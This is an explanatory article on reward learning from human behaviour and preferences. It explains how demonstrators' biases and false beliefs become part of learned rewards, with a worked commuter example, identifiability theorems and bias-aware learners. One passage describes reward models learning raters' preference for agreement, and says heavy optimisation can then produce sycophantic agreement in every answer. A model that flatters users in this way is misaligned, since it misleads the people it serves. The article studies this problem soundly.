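# Detecting when a learned reward has absorbed the demonstrator's mistakes and limitations

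## How a reward is inferred from people, and how their mistakes enter it

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer infers what people want from what they do, or from which of two results they prefer. It produces a reward function, a rule that gives every outcome a score, and engineers then train a system to score highly. They learn the rule from people because few people can write one down for a complex task. But people misjudge, give in to temptation and act on false beliefs, so a method that assumes their choices always reflect what they want will include some of those failings in the reward. This is hard to detect because the behaviour that contains the mistake is often the only record of what the person wanted.

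A reward learner is any method that infers a reward function from the actions of demonstrators or the judgments of raters. A demonstrator performs a task, such as driving a car, and the learner treats those actions as evidence of what the demonstrator wants. A rater compares or scores a machine's outputs.

### Rewards, policies and planners

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to increase a score. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates it with a thermostat. The state is the room's temperature, the action is to turn the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A simple policy is to turn the heater on below 70°F. The discount factor γ, a number between 0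 and 1, sets how much weight later rewards get. With γ at 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about 35% as much as the same reward now.

The value of an action takes in the immediate reward and whatever follows from it:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

Here T is the probability that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s'.

People have policies too, in that they tend to do certain things in certain situations. A planner turns what they want into those tendencies. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) defines a planner as an algorithm that takes a description of the world and a reward function and returns a policy. A human planner includes every bias and shortcut in the person's thinking.

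Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from behaviour, the reverse of planning. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell defined the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. They found that even a flawless demonstrator's behaviour does not determine the reward, because a large set of reward functions makes the same policy optimal. A reward of zero everywhere, for example, is consistent with any behaviour. Real demonstrators are not flawless, so a reward learner also has to assume something about how their behaviour falls short of optimal.

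### The Boltzmann and Bradley-Terry formulas

The usual assumption is Boltzmann rationality: people choose better options more often, with a probability that grows exponentially in the option's value. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, use it to describe many kinds of human feedback at once. For an option a with value V(a), out of a set of options b,

$$P(a) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, V(a))}{\sum_b \exp(\beta\, V(b))}$$

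The constant β is the rationality parameter. When β is zero, every option is equally likely, and as β grows, the probability of choosing the best option approaches one. Jeon and colleagues also give a reason for choosing this formula over others. If we know only that a person's choices are, on average, within some margin of the best available, the Boltzmann formula gives the distribution with the fewest further assumptions. A wider margin means a lower β.

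With only two options, dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(βV(1)) leaves

$$P(1 \text{ over } 2) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-\beta\,[V(1) - V(2)])}$$

With β set to 1, this is the Bradley-Terry formula, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952 to turn paired comparisons into scores. It predicts that people choose each of two equally good options half the time, an option that is better by one unit 73% of the time, and an option that is better by three units 95% of the time. Only the difference in value matters, so adding ten points to every option doesn't change the predictions. Only the product of β and this difference can be inferred from choices. A careful person with a mild preference and a careless person with a strong one can produce the same pattern of choices, so modellers usually assume a value for β.

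*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied the two-option formula to neural networks. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and marked the clip they preferred, typically within three to five seconds. One network learned to score the clips so that the formula would predict the contractors' choices from the scores, while a second network learned to act in ways that scored well. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a behaviour that is hard to write a reward for by hand.

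Language-model developers adopted this method. Their reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number for a prompt and its answer. Training lowers the loss −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where σ is the S-shaped curve in the Bradley-Terry formula, which pushes the preferred answer's score above the rejected one's. This fits the reward model to the raters' preferences. The true reward is unobserved, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out. It also warns that pooling many raters does not recover a neutral human preference, since the score depends on how the developers sampled the raters and which loss they chose. Differing in taste does not make raters wrong, but a single number per answer cannot show that they differ.

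Lambert describes learning from preferences as one of several stages in current training. Where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics or code, developers increasingly reward correctness directly. Human comparisons matter most for tone, style and other qualities with no right answer, where evidence against a rater's judgement is also hardest to find.

### A worked example: the commuter

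Suppose a commuter chooses each morning between a slow road and a fast one. The fast road is almost always open. The commuter wrongly believes that it is often closed, and takes the slow road on 80% of days. A reward learner has the record of trips, knows nothing of the belief, and assumes a β of 1. Writing d for the extra value of the slow road, it solves

$$0.8 = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-d)}, \qquad d = \ln\frac{0.8}{0.2} = \ln 4 \approx 1.39$$

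It infers that the slow road is worth 1.39 units more to this person than the fast one.

Suppose the fast road is worth 1 unit more than the slow road when open and 5 units less when closed. A commuter who expects a closure on 40% of days expects the fast road to be worth 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 5 = −1.4 units relative to the slow road, and by the Boltzmann formula takes the slow road about 80% of the time. But the commuter prefers the open fast road by 1 unit, so the learned reward has both the wrong sign and the wrong size.

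More data makes the learner more confident in its false conclusion. The standard error of d is 1/√(n × 0.8 × 0.2), where n is the number of days. After 10 days it is about 0.79, and the 95% interval for d runs from −0.16 to 2.94. This interval includes zero, so a cautious analyst would not yet say which road the commuter likes. After 1,000 days the standard error is 0.08 and the interval runs from 1.23 to 1.54, so the learner is nearly certain. The standard error measures how much the estimate would vary if the same commuter kept choosing in the same way. It does not account for a wrong assumption about why the commuter chooses. Researchers call this mismatch between the planner the learner assumes and the one the person has misspecification.

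Adjusting β does not help either. The inferred gap is 0.69 at β = 2 and 2.77 at β = 0.5, but the slow road gets the higher inferred reward at every positive β.

A different commuter, who knows that the fast road is open but enjoys the view from the slow one, could make the same thousand trips, so the trips alone can't distinguish the two people. Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018 that behavior alone cannot, in general, separate a person's preferences from their mistakes. To tell the commuters apart, one could ask each of them how often the fast road closes, or give them a live traffic map and see who changes route.

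### Slips, biases and limitations

The commuter's failing is of one kind among several, and they do different things to a learned reward.

Random slips, such as pressing the wrong key or briefly losing attention, have no consistent direction. The Boltzmann formula allows for slips but makes them rare when the stakes are high, and real carelessness may not follow that pattern. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, however obvious the comparison. If a tenth of answers are coin flips, even a unanimous preference shows up as 95% agreement, and a learner that made no allowance for this would estimate the gap between the two scores at ln 19, or 2.94 units, however large it really was. Such slips squeeze the scores together but, given enough data, don't change the order of the options.

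Systematic biases shift a person's choices in the same direction each time. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, focus on time inconsistency. For example, a person may take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, yet prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. They also describe someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model that treats the smoking as a preference plus noise may predict the smoker's behavior very well and still be wrong about what the smoker values, so good prediction is weak evidence of a correct reward. Shah and colleagues describe a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. Inferring that the student likes losing sleep over deadlines and then missing them would be absurd.

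A demonstrator's limitations are things they lack, such as a true belief (as with the commuter), knowledge of the options, or skill. A demonstration doesn't list the options the person chose from, so the learner has to guess them, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can spoil the inference. If a driver has never heard of a third road, a learner with that road on its map will mistake the driver's ignorance for dislike. As an example of missing skill, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, mention operators of a robotic arm who do not know its controls well, and whose clumsy movements lead the robot to infer the wrong goal.

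Some of a demonstrator's limitations fade over the course of the demonstrations. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers a film service whose user is still finding out which genres they enjoy. The early choices are experiments, and a method that assumes near-optimal behaviour will misread them as tastes. The paper proves that if the user's average shortfall per choice shrinks towards zero, an observer can eventually match the user's best option. Without stronger assumptions about how the user learns, no method can guarantee to recover how much the user values each of the other options.

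These categories overlap. The student's planning fallacy, for example, is both a bias and a false belief about how long papers take. The division is still useful to an auditor because the failings respond differently to treatment. Slips average out over repeated judgements, and limitations tend to go away when people get the missing facts, time or practice, but a bias may remain even then.

Biases and limitations often get into the reward by the same route. In the formula for the value of an action, the commuter's false belief is a wrong T, the probability of what follows an action, and short-sightedness is a discount factor γ that is too low. If the learner assumes the person uses the correct T and γ, it can only adjust the reward to explain behaviour that doesn't fit.

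### Absorbed errors and learner's shortcuts

An absorbed error is a human mistake or limitation that the learned reward treats as something people want. The commuter's 1.39 units are one example. Another would be the extra score a reward model gives to confident wrong answers because it learned from raters who had no time to check them.

Some faults in a learned reward are the learner's shortcuts rather than errors absorbed from people. Suppose that the better answers in the training comparisons happened to contain more bullet points, although the raters did not care about bullet points. A reward model may still learn to give higher scores to answers with bullet points, even where they do no good. To tell such a shortcut from an absorbed error, one needs to know which answers the raters prefer and which are better by an independent standard. An independent standard is evidence of what is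 right or wanted that does not share the suspected error, such as a known correct answer.

| | Raters favour the feature | Independent standard favours it | Learned reward favours it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine want | yes | yes | yes |
| Absorbed error | yes | no | yes |
| Learner's shortcut | no | no | yes |

There is good evidence that reward models take on preferences from sources other than their raters. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models from two language models, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, using identical comparisons and settings. They then used the reward models to score every word in the vocabulary as an answer to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. Models built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement higher, and models built on Gemma ranked words about relationships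 higher. The raters cannot explain this difference, since the comparisons were the same. The gap narrowed early in training on about 77,000 comparisons and then held steady. Countering it took about 100,000 comparisons or more, and a third family, Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000. The experiment does not show which model is closer to the raters' own values, and questions like this one have no correct answer. It therefore shows that the learner influences the reward, but does not quite establish a shortcut in the strict sense.

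An auditor who confuses a shortcut with an absorbed error will choose the wrong fix. More comparisons from the same raters may correct a shortcut, particularly if they include cases where the cue doesn't match the raters' judgement. But they entrench an absorbed error, just as the extra 990 days did with the commuter. An absorbed error calls for raters with more time or knowledge, or for a learner with a better account of how raters err. The most common check on a reward model measures how often it agrees with fresh labels from the same pool of raters. This check can expose a shortcut, but a reward model that has absorbed the raters' errors will score higher on it because of those errors.

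### When a system optimises the learned reward

A machine that only copied people would make their errors at roughly the human rate. A program that imitated the commuter would take the slow road on 80% of days and the fast road on the rest. Researchers infer a reward instead because it carries over to situations the person never faced. *Learning from humans*, an introductory article in The Gradient, quotes Ng and Russell's description of the reward as the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". Any error the reward has absorbed also carries over to those new situations.

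The mistake also grows, because stronger optimisation makes the system choose the action with the higher learned reward more often. Christian and colleagues give the standard formula for a system trained to raise its reward without straying too far from its starting behaviour: the new probability of each action is proportional to the old one times exp(k × reward), where k is the optimisation strength. (Papers often write k as β too, but it is unrelated to the β used for human rationality.) If the system starts with an even split between the two roads and is trained on the commuter's learned reward, at a strength of 1 it takes the slow road 80% of the time, as the commuter did. At 2 the figure is 94%, and at 3 it is more than 98%.

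The learned reward can also cause mistakes in new situations. A commuter who sees on a live map that the fast road is open will change route, but a system that maximises the learned reward will stay on the slow road, because the reward attaches the 1.39 units to the slow road itself and contains nothing about closures that a map could correct. If the learner has also found that each minute of driving lowers this person's reward by 0.1 units, the system will accept nearly 14 extra minutes on a slow road to satisfy a preference that does not exist. Hong and colleagues note that there are always environments that amplify a small disagreement between the learned and the true reward, so nobody can bound the harm in advance without knowing where a system will operate.

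Reward models for language systems have the same mismatch between training and use. They learn to predict which of two existing answers a rater will prefer, but developers use them to steer the writing of new ones. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) names this mismatch as a possible cause of poor policies. Lambert argues in the lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* that subtle biases pass straight from the data into the model and that heavy optimisation amplifies them. Raters' slight preference for answers that agree with them, which researchers call sycophancy, may decide only a few close comparisons in the training data, but a system trained to raise its score can produce that agreement in every answer.

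## Why behaviour alone cannot separate what people want from how they err

A commuter who takes the slow road a thousand times may like the view or may wrongly believe that the faster road is closed, and the trips fit both explanations equally well. A milder ambiguity remains even when the observer knows how the person plans, as Ng and Russell found for flawless demonstrators. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the same problem in econometrics, where researchers also infer preferences from sequences of choices. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains how much of the reward remains undetermined when the person is known to follow a Boltzmann rule. Adding a bonus to each state, which the person collects on arriving and gives back on leaving (with an allowance for discounting), does not change any choice.

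An observer can resolve many ambiguities of this kind by watching an optimal agent in enough different environments. But more environments may not help if the observer does not know how the person errs.

### Every reward fits some planner

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) assume an observer with far more information than any real observer has. This observer knows the environment perfectly and knows the person's whole policy, which is what the person would do in every situation, including those that never arise. Watching the person for longer would therefore add nothing.

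They describe the person as a pair (p, R). The reward R gives each action in each state a number between −1 and 1, and the planner p turns a reward into a policy. If π is the observed policy, a pair is compatible with the evidence when

$$p(R) = \pi$$

The theorem is that for every policy π and every reward R, some planner produces π when given R. One such planner returns π whatever reward it receives. Someone with that planner would behave as observed whether they loved the fast road, hated it or cared about nothing, so behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward.

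That planner is an extreme case, and Armstrong and Mindermann use it to build the first of three "degenerate" pairs:

- The indifferent planner, which always returns π, goes with a reward of zero everywhere.
- The greedy planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, goes with a reward of 1 for whatever the person did and 0 for anything else.
- The anti-greedy planner, which takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, goes with the negative of that reward.

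If a planner p and a reward R together predict the behaviour π, then the reversed pair (−p, −R) predicts the same behaviour. The planner −p flips the sign of any reward it is given and then plans as p would, so (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π.

The proofs use deterministic policies, so the example here is a commuter who wrongly expects closures and always takes the slow road. Each row of the table below predicts the same trips.

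| Planner | Reward | What a machine maximising this reward does |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible, but expects too many closures | Open fast road 1, slow road 0, closed fast road −5 | Takes the fast road whenever it is open |
| Indifferent | 0 for everything | Treats both roads alike |
| Greedy | Slow road 1, fast road 0 | Always takes the slow road |
| Anti-greedy | Slow road −1, fast road 0 | Always takes the fast road, even when closed |
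| The first planner, reversed | Open fast road −1, slow road 0, closed fast road 5 | Takes the fast road only when it is closed |

Research on real travellers has the same problem. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of route and activity choice, warns that when a model leaves out part of the traveller's situation, the learned reward can absorb beliefs and constraints. Two methods may then produce the same policy even though their learned rewards represent different things.

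A machine that does not know R might try to hedge. Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a bound from Tom Everitt and colleagues (2017) that limits what hedging can achieve. The regret of a policy μ under a reward R is the value of the best policy for R minus the value of μ. For any μ the machine follows,

$$\max_{R}\ \mathrm{Reg}(\mu, R) \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\, \max_{\mu',\,R}\ \mathrm{Reg}(\mu', R)$$

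Behaviour cannot rule out either a reward R or its negative, −R. Take the R with the widest gap D between the values of its best and worst policies, and suppose the machine follows policy μ. If R is the true reward, the machine loses the difference in value between the best policy and μ. If −R is the true reward, the best and worst policies swap places, and the machine loses the difference between μ and the policy that was worst under R. The two losses add up to D, so at least one of them is D/2 or more. For example, suppose one road is worth 1 and the other −1, but the machine can't tell which is which. If it commits to a road, it may lose 2 units, and if it tosses a coin, it loses 1 on average whichever road is better. This is a worst case over all conceivable rewards, so it doesn't estimate how badly a typical inference goes wrong.

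### Why preferring simple explanations does not settle it

Scientists often face several theories that fit the data, and they favour the simplest, a habit known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, written K, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs an object. Their argument that the razor fails here starts from the fact that anyone who has a compatible pair can get the policy by applying p to R, which takes one short instruction. No compatible pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself. But a few short instructions also turn the policy into any of the degenerate pairs. For the greedy pair, the program needs only to give 1 to the action π would take, 0 to the others, and pick the maximum. So for every compatible pair (p, R),

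$$K(\text{degenerate pair}) \le K(p, R) + c$$

where c is the length of the extra instructions. The reversed pair is likewise within c of the original.

The size of c depends on the programming language. A language could encode the sensible pair as the single symbol 0 and require millions of symbols for every other pair, in which case the razor would work perfectly. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that the conversions between pairs be short. A language's F-complexity is the largest increase in length that a conversion can cause, and they call a language reasonable if its F-complexity is low. Common programming languages appear to qualify, since finding a maximum takes little more than a loop. But there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language, and the constant separating two languages can be arbitrarily large.

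A pair can also be within c of the simplest pair without being the simplest. If each extra bit of program halves a theory's starting probability, a reversed pair ten bits longer than the sensible one starts out about a thousand times less likely. The razor could then still select the right pair, provided it is the shortest. But there is little reason to expect the reversed pair to be longer than the sensible one, because a program that minimises a cost function is about as short as one that maximises a reward.

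Whether Occam's razor favours the degenerate pairs over the sensible pair depends on how complicated the sensible pair is. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it is much longer, since it must record the size of every bias in every situation. They cite an experiment on anchoring, the influence of irrelevant numbers on judgement, in which the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods. A sensible account of those people would have to include how strong the effect was and why it seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine, while the degenerate pairs need neither. Their other evidence is that centuries of work on human rationality have produced no simple rule for inferring what people want from their behaviour. They label this step a conjecture, and it could be false. If the shortest program for human behaviour happens to work by way of real wants and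 real biases, those could be identified by choosing the simplest explanation.

Other measures of simplicity are not clearly better. Counting a program's running time leaves the indifferent pair as simple as before, and the other two degenerate pairs as well if the planner is allowed to read the reward's source code. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex excludes all three pairs, but it may still allow a mixture that uses the indifferent pair in some states and the greedy pair in the rest.

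The machine-learning conference NIPS (2018) published three reviews of the paper. One reviewer objected that no experiment involved people, and that existing methods perform well enough despite a well-known ambiguity. The objection is fair for tasks people do well, but good performance on those tasks does not show that the inferred reward is right. Another reviewer pointed out that Everitt and colleagues had already proved the regret bound, and that the complexity argument relied on an unjustified assumption and a constant nobody had bounded. After reading the reply to the reviews, this reviewer found the assumption convincing and raised the score, but still saw little new in the regret bound and recommended emphasizing simplicity.

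### Normative assumptions

Something other than behaviour has to favour one pair over another. Armstrong and Mindermann call it a normative assumption: a belief about which rewards are likely, or about what counts as roughly rational, that observation cannot supply. They compare the problem to David Hume's argument that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is. It also appears in the formula for how well a reward explains a policy:

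$$P(\pi \mid R) = \sum_{p} P(\pi \mid R, p)\, P(p)$$

The last term is the probability of each planner before seeing any behaviour. The sum cannot be computed without it. Assuming Boltzmann rationality is one way to specify this term, since it puts all the probability on a single kind of planner.

More data cannot correct a bad choice of P(p) between two pairs that predict the same actions, because each observation multiplies the probability of both by the same factor and leaves their ratio unchanged. Armstrong's blog post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares this with a theory in which invisible angels push particles around exactly as general relativity predicts. No experiment could distinguish the two theories, but an engineer would get the same answers from either. With preferences the choice matters, because a machine will maximise whichever reward it is given. A commenter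 on the post gives an example in which one account of a person holds that drinking coffee is a mistake and that they would rather stop. Another holds that their mistake is never having tried heroin, which they would keep taking if they did. Both accounts can fit everything the person does.

In a 2015 essay, Paul Christiano imagined having unlimited computing power and a table listing what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The "easy goal inference problem" is to extract from this table any reasonable approximation to what the person wants, and Christiano considered it wide open. An ordinary learning system improves by predicting more accurately, but predicting human behaviour perfectly only allows a system to imitate it perfectly, mistakes included. To do better than the person, the system must know which parts of the behaviour to discard, so the model of human error is,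 in Christiano's words, "the main affair".

Christiano accepts that we can infer what people want from their behaviour in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, where people are nearly rational and a simple error model is nearly right. He doubts that this extends to designing a city or running a company. He also says cognitive science may find that the question of what people want is ill-defined. This doubt about stable preferences matters again when testing raters.

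### The same dispute in welfare economics

Economists face a version of this problem because they judge policies by what people choose. Their traditional method, revealed preference, treats choosing x over y as evidence that x is better for the chooser. Kőszegi and Rabin (2008) proved in *Choices, situations, and happiness* that choices alone cannot support such conclusions, even if people never make mistakes. Happiness may depend on which options a person had, as well as on the one they took. If it does, then for any record of choices and any set of options in it, we can assign happiness so that the person always chose rationally and was happiest facing that set. Someone who always shares money may enjoy sharing, or may share only out of guilt and wish they had never had the chance. Asking whether they want the chance to share does not help, because asking already gives them that chance.

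Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, respond by no longer trying to infer hidden objectives. They rank x above y only if the person never chooses y when x is available, under any conditions the analyst counts as relevant. This criterion never overrules a choice, but it leaves many options unranked. For example, if the commuter takes the slow road without a live map and the fast road with one, neither road ranks above the other.

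To break such a tie, an analyst has to disregard some of the choices. Asking people which of their choices should count only adds another choice, which may conflict with yet another, with no natural place to stop. Bernheim and Rangel would instead use evidence from psychology or neuroscience to identify choices made when the person misperceived the options, and drop those. They give the example of American visitors to Britain who look left and step into traffic coming from the right. An analyst following this rule could disregard the trips the commuter made without the map if evidence showed that the commuter misjudges closures.

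Kőszegi and Rabin are more hopeful about recovering what people want. Their method, from *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* (2008), starts with an assumption few would dispute, for example that people like money and do not care how a coin lands. The analyst can then infer people's beliefs from their bets and compare them with the true odds. If they differ, the analyst develops a theory of the mistake and uses it to interpret other choices.

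Kőszegi and Rabin's *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis* gives an example of inferring both a mistake and a preference from someone's choices. After a coin has come up heads three times, a person prefers a bet paying $85 on heads and $120 on tails to one paying $120 on heads and $90 on tails. With a fair coin, the rejected bet is worth $105 on average and the chosen one $102.50, so the person seems to think tails is due, an error known as the gambler's fallacy. After another three heads, the same person prefers four apples on heads and four oranges on tails to five oranges on heads and five apples on tails. They have given up a piece of fruit to get oranges on the side they expect, so they probably like oranges more. The analyst can infer this preference even though the choice served it badly. However, no choice could refute the alternative explanation that the person simply enjoys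 betting against streaks. Kőszegi and Rabin reject that explanation as implausible, which is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense.

*Behavioral Incentive Compatibility and Empirically Informed Welfare Analysis* (Rees-Jones, 2024) describes how economists increasingly model both people's welfare and the forces that lead them to unwise decisions.

### Agreement, speech and modest assumptions

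People often agree about when someone is being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this is consistent with the theorem, which applies to human observers too. People who agree must therefore share assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone. Encouragingly, researchers could try to write those assumptions down. But people do not always agree. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and a 1974 study in which people disagreed about the rational answer to a puzzle over lotteries, with some changing their minds after hearing an argument. Raters who share a bias will also agree with one another, so agreement cannot show that a judgement is free of error.

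Asking people what they want does not by itself resolve the ambiguity, because their answers are behaviour too. The commuter could say, after some thought, that they want the fast road whenever it is open, but the complete policy in the theorem already includes every answer they would give to every question. For any reward, some planner produces those same answers. To treat the answers as evidence of what the person wants, we have to assume that informed people mostly report their wants correctly. This is much weaker than assuming near-optimal behaviour everywhere, and it is often reasonable, but it can fail. For example, people's reports of their own values shift with the order of the questions.

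Looking inside the person would add evidence that behaviour lacks. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice calling Bob with a strong poker hand. One possible program for Alice estimates from the cards that she will probably win, and calls because she wants the money. Another estimates from Bob's confidence that she will probably lose, and calls because she wants to please him. Both programs produce the same action from opposite rewards, but anyone who read the code could tell them apart, as long as its labels meant what they seemed to mean. Brains have no such labels, so a neuroscientist would need further assumptions to say which activity represents a want.

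Modest assumptions can achieve a good deal. Suppose the original commuter, who took the slow road on 80% of days, gets a live map and takes the fast road on 73% of the days when the map shows it open. Assume that the map changes beliefs and leaves tastes alone, and that β is 1. The open fast road is then worth ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1 unit, more than the slow one. If the analyst also knows that a closed fast road is worth 5 units less than the slow one, the trips without the map reveal the closure rate q that the commuter expected:

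$$(1 - q)\cdot 1 - 5q = -1.39, \qquad q \approx 0.40$$

The calculation recovers both what the commuter wants and their mistake. But every trip is equally consistent with the commuter liking fast roads only while looking at a map. Only the assumption about tastes rules out that explanation.

A similar trade-off appears when people are still learning what they like. If such a person follows the Boltzmann formula, Abdel Sadek and colleagues can bound the error in every part of the inferred reward, with a bound that depends on how often the person visited each state. But they point out that following the formula exactly requires perfect knowledge of every action's value, which real people lack. Shah and colleagues try other assumptions, including that the goals of some tasks are known.

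### Consequences for an audit

An auditor cannot certify a learned reward by how well it predicts behaviour, since all five rows of the commuter's table predict perfectly. Any finding that a reward has absorbed an error depends on an assumption about what people want or how they err, and the auditor should state that assumption. This is also true when the auditor judges the reward against an independent standard. Marking a reward model down for favouring wrong sums, for example, assumes that people want correct sums, which hardly anyone would dispute. The assumption is more doubtful if the model is marked down for favouring a warm tone, and the auditor can check whether the finding still holds under a different one.

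The theorem also allows a reward learner to be proved wrong. Every reward fits some planner, but a particular planner combined with limits on the reward does not fit every behaviour. A learner that assumes that the commuter has fixed tastes and knows the true closure rate predicts no change of route when a map shows the fast road open. If the commuter does change route, the auditor knows that the learner's account is misspecified, though not yet which part is wrong.

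The regret bound covers every conceivable reward, but an auditor usually has a short list of plausible ones. Further evidence, such as the answer to a direct question, is worth gathering when the best action depends on which reward on that list is correct.

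## Reward learners that assume a particular kind of human error

A reward learner cannot infer from behaviour alone how a person errs, so every learner starts from an assumption about those errors. Most assume Boltzmann rationality, which treats errors as random slips. Others assume a particular bias, such as short-sightedness or a false belief, and infer the reward that would lead a person with that bias to act as observed.

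### Slips and habits

The Boltzmann model assumes that people make mistakes less often as the stakes rise, and that each choice is independent of the others, so one mistake doesn't help predict the next.

Many human errors repeat themselves instead. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, describe someone who can walk to work by three routes. Route B is the best, but the person takes route A four days in a row. A Boltzmann model that already has the right reward still predicts route B on the fifth day, as confidently as on the first, because the predicted action depends only on the current state:

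$$P(\text{action today} \mid \text{state today and all earlier days}) = P(\text{action today} \mid \text{state today})$$

A learner that does not know the reward can explain the repeated choice of route A only by giving that route a higher reward, so the habit becomes an error in the learned reward. A fixed β also treats all deviations as the same kind of noise. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) tries to remedy this by changing β.

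Laidlaw and Dragan apply the Boltzmann formula to whole policies instead of single actions. They assume that a person has policy π with probability

$$P(\pi) \propto \exp(\beta\, J(\pi))$$

where J(π) is the discounted reward that the policy earns on average. Better policies are still more likely, but people keep whichever policy they have, so each action helps to predict the next.

For example, suppose a commuter's fast road is worth 1 unit more than the slow one, and the commuter has one of two habits, taking the slow road on 95% of days or taking the fast road on 95% of days. With β at 1 and J as the average reward per day, the slow habit starts with a probability of 29%, and the model predicts a 31% chance of a slow trip on the first day. The predicted chance for the next day rises to 85% after one slow trip and 95% after four. The ordinary Boltzmann model predicts 27% every day.

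Laidlaw and Dragan tested both models on recordings of real people playing Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. The Boltzmann model predicted the players' actions no better than random guessing in any of the three kitchens. The policy distribution did nearly as well as a network trained to copy human players, although it had watched each player for less than three minutes. (A second experiment, on how well a machine could cooperate with a player, used a simulated partner.)

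Both models were given the game's reward, so the experiment did not test reward learning. Laidlaw and Dragan argue that a model which cannot explain behaviour when the reward is known cannot recover an unknown reward. They expect their own model to do better, but left testing this to later work. Their formula implies that a learner using it would be less overconfident. A thousand trips would establish the commuter's habit, but the habit would count as a single choice, so the learner would not become almost certain about the reward. It would still lean towards inferring that the slow road has the higher reward, because the model assumes that most people have good habits.

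### Changing one term of the Bellman equation

A habit model can predict that a mistake will recur without explaining it. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, model the causes by altering the Bellman equation, which restates the earlier formula for the value of an action as the value V of a state:

$$V(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[\,r(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\,\big]$$

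The equation describes a perfect planner, and changing any part of it produces a different bias.

| Part changed | Bias | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| The maximum | Boltzmann noise | Averages over actions, giving better ones more weight |
| The probabilities T | Illusion of control | Raises each probability to the power n and rescales, so that with n above 1 likely outcomes seem almost certain |
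| The probabilities T | Optimism or pessimism | Overestimates the chance of good outcomes, or of bad ones |
| The reward r | Loss aversion | Compresses large gains and losses, then multiplies losses by a constant |
| The sum of present and future | Neglect of duration | Judges a course of action by its best moment instead of its total |
| The discounting | Myopia | Uses too low a γ, or looks only h steps ahead |
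| The discounting | Hyperbolic discounting | Discounts steeply over the near future and gently after that |

For optimism and pessimism, Chan and colleagues replace the true probabilities with

$$T_\omega(s' \mid s,a) \propto T(s' \mid s,a)\, \exp\!\big(\omega\,[\,r(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\,]\big)$$

A planner with a positive ω is an optimist, and one with a negative ω is a pessimist. Suppose the commuter's fast road closes on 5% of days and gives a reward of 1 when open and −5 when closed, with no later consequences. A pessimist with an ω of −0.42 would plan as if the road closed on 40% of days, which is what the commuter believed.

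The formula for the illusion of control can produce the same belief. With n at 0.14, it pushes all probabilities towards equality, and 5% again becomes 40%. A learner cannot distinguish these two biases from the commuter's trips, but it could from other choices. If a third road had a 5% chance of a pleasant surprise, the pessimist would put the chance below 5%, while a person with the other bias would put it at 40%. A learner can therefore tell which bias people have only if it sees them in varied situations and its list of candidate biases includes the right one.

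### Temptation

Evans and colleagues built a reward learner that allows for hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward d steps away counts for

$$\frac{1}{1 + kd}$$

of its full value. Suppose k is 1, a donut is worth 6 units and a meal at a vegetarian café is worth 10. Someone four steps from the donut shop and seven from the café values the donut at 6/5 = 1.2 and the meal at 10/8 = 1.25, so they set out for the café. If their path passes the donut shop, then at its door the donut is worth the full 6, while the meal, still three steps away, is worth only 10/4 = 2.5. An ordinary discount factor γ cannot cause this change of mind, because walking four steps raises both values by the same proportion.

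Evans and colleagues distinguish two kinds of people with this bias. A naive person does not foresee the change of mind, so they walk past the donut shop and give in. A sophisticated person foresees it and takes a longer route to avoid the shop.

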